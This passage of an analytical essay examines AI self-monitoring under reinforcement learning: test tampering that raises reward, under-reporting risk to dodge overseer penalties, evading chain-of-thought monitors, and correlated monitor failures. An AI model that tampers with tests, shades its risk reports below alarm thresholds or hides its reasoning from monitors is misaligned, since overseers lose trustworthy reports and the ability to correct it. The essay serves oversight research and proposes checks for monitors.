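For Qwen3-8B, the final score is 63% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training, which is encouraging. But a model that is consistently wrong will faithfully report high confidence, and Yax and colleagues found many such errors.

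All these repairs make the monitor more accurate about its target, but none of them adds misconduct to that target. If the grader accepts a tampered test as a pass, then 1[correct] is 1 in the formula Damani and colleagues used. An agent with a 30% chance of passing honestly would earn 0.09 on average for trying honestly and reporting 30% confidence, and 0.96 for tampering and reporting 98%. Better calibration would make the agent more confident about its tampered runs.

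### Concepts that reward did not create

A language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining when reinforcement learning starts, including what people consider cheating and why they object to it. The argument so far leaves this out and treats the monitor as if it had learned everything from reward. Training a value estimate to predict E[R | s] limits what that estimate will reflect, but not what the rest of the network can represent. This is probably why models could admit to gaming their tests when asked.

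Seth Herd builds a more hopeful case on this in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. People often feel an urge to hit someone but usually stop themselves, because they inspect the impulse before acting on it. Herd suggests that better error-catching could similarly help an AI system whose values are mostly good but vary with the situation. Before hacking unit tests, such a system could work out that doing so conflicts with most of its training and instructions. It could also become suspicious if it suddenly decided to save a new goal to its memory as a high priority.

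A reader of the essay pointed out, and Herd agreed, that some misbehaviour is a failure of ability, since a system has to work out the right action before it can take it. A habit of stopping to check would help in those cases, whatever reward had produced the habit. Herd also cites a common view among researchers that reinforcement learning mostly selects among skills a model already has. If that is right, reward training is unlikely to erase the concept of cheating.

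Selection can still change how a model uses the concept. Suppose an agent's review step flags tampering as wrong in half of the runs where the agent is stuck, and the agent then doesn't tamper. Those runs pass 30% of the time, and the others pass 98% of the time. The average score is 0.64, so runs with an objection score 0.34 below average and the others 0.34 above. Many training methods reinforce whatever scores above average, so the objection becomes rarer or the agent learns to carry on despite it. Training puts little pressure on the agent to lose its knowledge that tampering is cheating, because the knowledge alone doesn't lower the score, but it tends to weaken the effect of that knowledge on the agent's behaviour.

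One reader of the essay expected better metacognition to reduce errors much more in coding than in conversation, where a flattering answer often pleases the user more than a correct one. The reply conceded that training will be mixed and that the motive to flatter will remain, but predicted that many checking skills are general enough to help. Neither side had evidence from a model trained this way.

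Herd cautions that better metacognition would make a misaligned system more consistently misaligned. This applies here too, because such a system would catch its lapses into good behaviour as errors. Herd adds that better metacognition could hide misalignment and lead people to put less effort into fixing it. Liu and colleagues' survey mentions that systems able to monitor themselves well might also alter their outputs or internal signals to evade oversight.

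Herd's mechanism and the reward argument can both be right, because they apply to different kinds of failure. Better checking should help most with lapses that the reward doesn't favour, such as carelessly breaking a rule or misreading an instruction. It should help least where breaking the rule reliably increases reward, unless other training gives the agent a strong enough reason to refuse.

### What the score covers

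Whether performance training teaches a monitor to warn about a failure depends on what the failure does to the score:

| Effect on the score | Examples | What the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Code that fails its tests, a wrong answer to a maths problem | To warn |
| Leaves it unchanged | Leaked passwords, damage that appears after scoring | Nothing about this failure |
| Raises it | Tampering that goes unnoticed, flattery that raters like | To expect success |

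Even when failures lower the score, the monitor catches only some of them. It needs enough examples to learn from, and it may still miss errors the system makes confidently.

A failure's group can depend on when the harm occurs. Suppose an agent writes code that passes its tests but corrupts a customer's records a month later. The training run has ended by then, so r never includes the loss. Even within a very long run, a discount of γ = 0.99 reduces a loss 500 steps later to less than 1% of its size.

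Developers can check which group a kind of misconduct belongs to by having people read and label a sample of runs, then comparing the scores of runs with and without the misconduct. They need to compare runs on equally hard tasks. In the thousand coding runs, the tampered runs scored 1 on average and the rest scored 0.89, so tampering appears to add only 0.11. If the agent would have failed the 50 tasks in the tampered runs without tampering, then tampering added a full point each time.

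## What changes when overseers act on the signal

Developers can include more kinds of harm in an agent's training score, but overseers' reactions to its warnings can also affect that score. If a warning leads to delays and rejections that lower the agent's score in later training, the agent scores higher by reporting less risk than it estimates.

### How a cost changes the best report

Suppose an agent estimates a probability p that its work contains a serious fault, and reports a probability r. Under the quadratic score that Hathidara used for confidence, the agent earns 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² on average, so the honest report, r = p, does best. Now add a cost of λ for each unit of reported risk:

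1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² − λr

As r rises, this total changes at a rate of −2(r − p) − λ. The rate is zero at the best report, which is therefore

r = p − λ/2

or 0 if p is below λ/2.

For example, if p is 0.30 and λ is 0.4, the best report is 0.10. Compared with an honest report, it loses 0.04 in accuracy but reduces the penalty for higher reports by 0.08. An alarm set at 0.25 would have sounded for the honest report but doesn't sound for this one. It now sounds only if the agent's real estimate is at least 0.45.

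Training reinforces reports that score above average, so it can move the agent's reports towards 0.10 without the agent intending to mislead anyone. Similarly, rewarding people for being believed raised their private confidence.

An overseer who knew λ could correct for it by lowering the alarm threshold to 0.05. Every estimate above 0.20 moves down by the same amount, so the reports are less well calibrated but stay in the same order. Estimates below 0.20 all become 0, so the differences between them are lost. The overseer probably won't know λ, and it may vary from task to task.

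In practice, an agent is often penalized only when an alarm is triggered. If each hold lowers the agent's score by 0.04, an agent with an estimate of 0.30 can avoid the hold by reporting just under the threshold of 0.25, which lowers its accuracy score by 0.0025. Under-reporting gives the agent a higher total score for every estimate between 0.25 and 0.45, so an unusual number of reports just below the threshold would be a warning sign.

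Economists and computer scientists first studied this problem in human experts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who uses a rain forecast to choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so gains from predicting rain. Boutilier's remedy is to subtract that gain from the forecaster's payment, so that an honest forecast is again the forecaster's best choice. The equivalent for an agent is to credit it 0.04 whenever the overseer holds its work.

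This works only if the overseer knows how much the agent has at stake. If the overseer knows each stake to within δ, Boutilier's bounds imply that the agent's best report under the quadratic score is at most √δ from the truth, so an uncertainty of 0.01 still allows a shift of up to 0.10. Boutilier adds that keeping the decision rule secret weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. OpenAI takes the simpler approach of keeping λ at zero by rewarding confessions separately.

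An agent can also report honestly without inspecting its work. If 30% of the work is faulty, an agent that always reports 0.30 earns 0.79 on average, while one that inspects the work and always finds out whether it is faulty earns 1. If the report counts for a tenth of the total reward, inspection adds only 0.021, so an agent that loses more than that in time does better not to inspect. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes the same point about paid analysts, and also shows that the quadratic score stops rewarding honesty if the analyst dislikes risk.

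### Four uses, from the least pressure to the most

Overseers can keep a signal out of the score, but not always completely. The uses below run from the least pressure on the signal to the most:

| Use of the signal | How it can affect training |
|---|---|
| Reading it only | By accident |
| Investigating when it is high | Through the changes that developers make afterwards |
| Choosing between trained versions | Through which version the developer keeps |
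| Using it as a reward | Directly, throughout training |

The argument for only reading the signal, without acting on it, is that the signal stays useful as evidence. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method they use to find out how the model produced it. Otherwise they can no longer see the model's reasoning where they most need to. The drawback is that reading a warning prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it.

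Reading a model's self-monitoring without training on it is also harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among others, and went unnoticed for a long time. Even without such errors, training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning less informative to a monitor, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

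If overseers respond to the signal by investigating, a person checks it before it has any consequence, so a false alarm wastes some time but doesn't affect the model's training. However, Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a reading from inside a network probably won't persuade people to take expensive action. On this view, investigators can use the signal mainly to decide where to look, and they still have to find something the model did.

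How developers respond to a flag determines the training pressure on the model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) lists several responses milder than a penalty, such as repairing the task that allowed the cheating or leaving the flagged run out of the training data. Repairing the task seems best, because it removes the reward for cheating whether or not the monitor flags it. Leaving out flagged runs is less complete. If a monitor flags 40 of 50 tampered runs, training still rewards the other ten.

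A developer can also train several versions of a model and discard those that a detector flags. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott compares this with training models to pass the detector. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, and that 90% of aligned models pass the detector while 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and passing is easy to learn without becoming aligned, nearly all of them will pass and only about 10% of those will be aligned.

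Selection works here because it doesn't push any individual model towards passing. But only 18% of the models pass, so the developer has to train five or six on average to get one that does, and few companies could afford that for their largest models. The result also depends on the starting figures. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, selection raises the chance of getting an aligned model to 2%.

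One reader objected that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that each idea works 20% of the time and an even chance that none ever works. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes now ends up with an aligned one only about 35% of the time, because when no idea works, every model that passes is misaligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also increase the share of models that are aligned. If training raised that share from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, the developer would still do better than with selection, which reached 50%. Selection therefore isn't always better, but a developer who needed to know whether the training had worked could no longer use the test to find out.

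The arguments for and against acting on the signal are strongest when overseers use it as a reward. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, observes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training relies on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Nanda adds that some goals may be easier to specify using a network's internals, such as goals that depend on whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

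In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to detect claims it had probably made up. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored its response to supply the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't change the score just by changing its own activations. The full system produced 58% fewer made-up claims than the original model.

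The reward accounts for only part of that 58% reduction. About 10 points came from the model making up less to begin with, 35 from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Before this training, monitoring the model and inserting its corrections already reduced fabrication by about 31%. The training also didn't reward the model for making things up, so this was an easier case than misconduct that raises the score.

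The main argument against penalising what a monitor detects is that this can remove the signs of misconduct without stopping it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes this danger seriously but cites experiments in which strong detectors, or several different ones together, mostly led to honest behaviour, while weak ones led to evasion. It also cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that rewarding a model's reasoning made that reasoning less useful to monitors when the reward conflicted with the one on the output. Goodfire's *Intentional design* similarly recommends not working against what training pushes the model to learn. Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, has a commercial interest in these methods.

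The misconduct that overseers care about most is cheating that raises the task reward, and this is where training on a self-monitoring signal is most likely to conflict with that reward. This is a good reason to keep at least one signal out of training entirely. That signal must also fail in different cases from the signals used in training, or it will miss the same misconduct they do.

### Does dependence protect the signal?

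According to the argument from dependence, the self-monitoring signal should stay reliable even when overseers act on it. If an agent needs its error-checking to do its work, training can't corrupt the checking without lowering performance.

This holds if the agent uses the same risk estimate for its report and for deciding whether to try again. Suppose it tries again whenever the estimate is at least 0.25, and that trying again adds 0.15 to its average score. With λ at 0.4, lowering the estimate from 0.30 to 0.10 gains 0.04 on the report but loses 0.15 on the task, so it isn't worthwhile. With λ at 1, however, the protection fails, because lowering the estimate to zero gains 0.21, which is more than the 0.15 from trying again.

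Even this protection disappears if the agent can use one number and report another. It uses 0.30 to decide whether to try again, reports 0.10, and gains 0.04 without doing its work any worse. A model can do this whenever its report is a separate piece of text. The gap often exists before anyone applies pressure. In one case, a probe separated right from wrong answers far better than the model's stated confidence did.

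Reading the activations directly should make such a split harder, but may not prevent it. A reader of Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) suggested that people's sense of what others feel is a robust signal because it is useful for so much else in life. Byrnes replied that usefulness doesn't address the problem, because if training gets around an interpretability tool, the accurate model still works but the tool no longer detects it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* adds that training can change how a network stores information much more easily than it can change the computation that uses it.

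Byrnes thinks a reward can safely depend on some signals. In his simplified account of the brain, beliefs and desires are separate, and rewards change desires without directly changing the beliefs that trigger them. The reward therefore can't directly distort the signals it depends on. He acknowledges that it could still distort them indirectly, and that current language models don't have this separation.

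The reply defeats the strong form of the argument, since a system's need for a component protects the component and not the overseer's view of it. How often the two come apart is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers could measure a signal, attach consequences to it during further training, and measure again. They would need to track the task score, the accuracy of the overseer's original reading, and the accuracy of a new probe trained afterwards:

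| Original reading | Task score | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Unchanged | Accurate | Dependence protected the signal, or the pressure was too weak to matter |
| Less accurate | Unchanged | Accurate | Internal use and outward report came apart |
| Less accurate | Lower | Inaccurate | Training damaged the component, at a cost to performance |
| Less accurate | Unchanged | Inaccurate | The system didn't need the component, or the probe can't read its new form |

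The second row would be the strongest evidence against relying on dependence. Researchers would need to increase the pressure and repeat the test to separate the two explanations in the first row. They would also have to compare the results with those from a copy that received the same training without the consequences, because any further training can make an old probe less accurate.

Nanda lists several of these questions as open, including whether a new probe would still work after a model had trained against a frozen one. Nanda thinks it probably would, and worries more about developers who keep retraining the probe during training, because that pressures the model to make the information unreadable to any probe.

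### When both monitors miss the same thing

An overseer who doubts a self-monitor can add an outside one, and stop an action if either objects. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous actions. How many get past both depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| Overlap | Dangerous actions that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The two fail independently | 10 (1%) |
| The self-monitor fails in half the cases that the outside one misses | 50 (5%) |
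| The two miss exactly the same cases | 100 (10%) |

In the middle case, an overseer who assumed the two monitors were independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of five, even though each monitor would be exactly as accurate as it was in its separate tests.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If the monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of cases and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

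m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With both shares at 0.10, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The 5% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

To measure how correlated models' errors are in practice, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and compared their written answers with probes on their activations. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims in their written answers, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. The rate was lower entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 against 0.25), so using probes didn't make a second check more independent.

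Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one type of probe, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, the share rose slightly. In the example of the two monitors, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each monitor's miss rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0%.

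These models were judging fixed claims. A self-monitor shares its weights with the system that made the mistake, so its errors may overlap more with that system's. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

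Acting on the signals could further increase the overlap between the faults an agent reports and those an outside monitor catches. If training penalises the agent for an unreported fault only when the outside monitor catches it, the agent gets the most reward by reporting what that monitor would catch anyway. Its self-monitor would then score well in routine comparisons while adding almost nothing to what the outside monitor finds.

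Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least six errors. An overseer could do the same with "the agent had permission" and "the agent did not have permission". This check misses errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

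### Checks before relying on a self-monitor

An overseer can learn a lot about a self-monitor before relying on it. The four checks below test different things, and passing one is weak evidence of passing the others.

1. Plant faults of the kind that matter. An overseer who fears leaked data should plant leaks, since a good record on failed software tests may not carry over. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models had to catch a value that was of the wrong kind for its field. They scored 60.9% on average, although a 20-line program could catch every case. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The test should therefore use the same instructions as the real system, without hints about the planted fault. It also needs enough cases, because a monitor that catches all of 30 planted faults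 could still miss nearly 10% of such faults in general. And *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the same act can be a mistake by one agent and deliberate in another, so planted faults can't fully test whether a monitor recognises intent.

2. Compare it with an outside model given the same inputs. If the outside model does equally well from the same log, the self-monitor's access to its own system adds nothing that the overseer can use. The overseer should also count how many of the outside model's misses the self-monitor catches. If the outside model misses 10 of 100 planted faults, a self-monitor with a 10% miss rate would catch nine of those if the errors were independent, but only five in the middle row of the table above.

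3. Disable the component and see whether performance falls, since a probe can also read signals that the system doesn't use. If performance stays the same, the developer may have no commercial reason to notice when the component fails. If it falls, the component matters to the task, but the overseer still has to check separately that the outward report is accurate.

4. Repeat all of this after further training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* warns that a test which works on a weak model may be easy for a more capable one to pass without deserving to. A new use calls for new tests too. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues note that a model may monitor itself well in one field and poorly in another, which could make it risky to deploy. Overseers should keep some planted faults out of all training, and write new ones for each round, so that a model can't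 pass by having learned the old ones.
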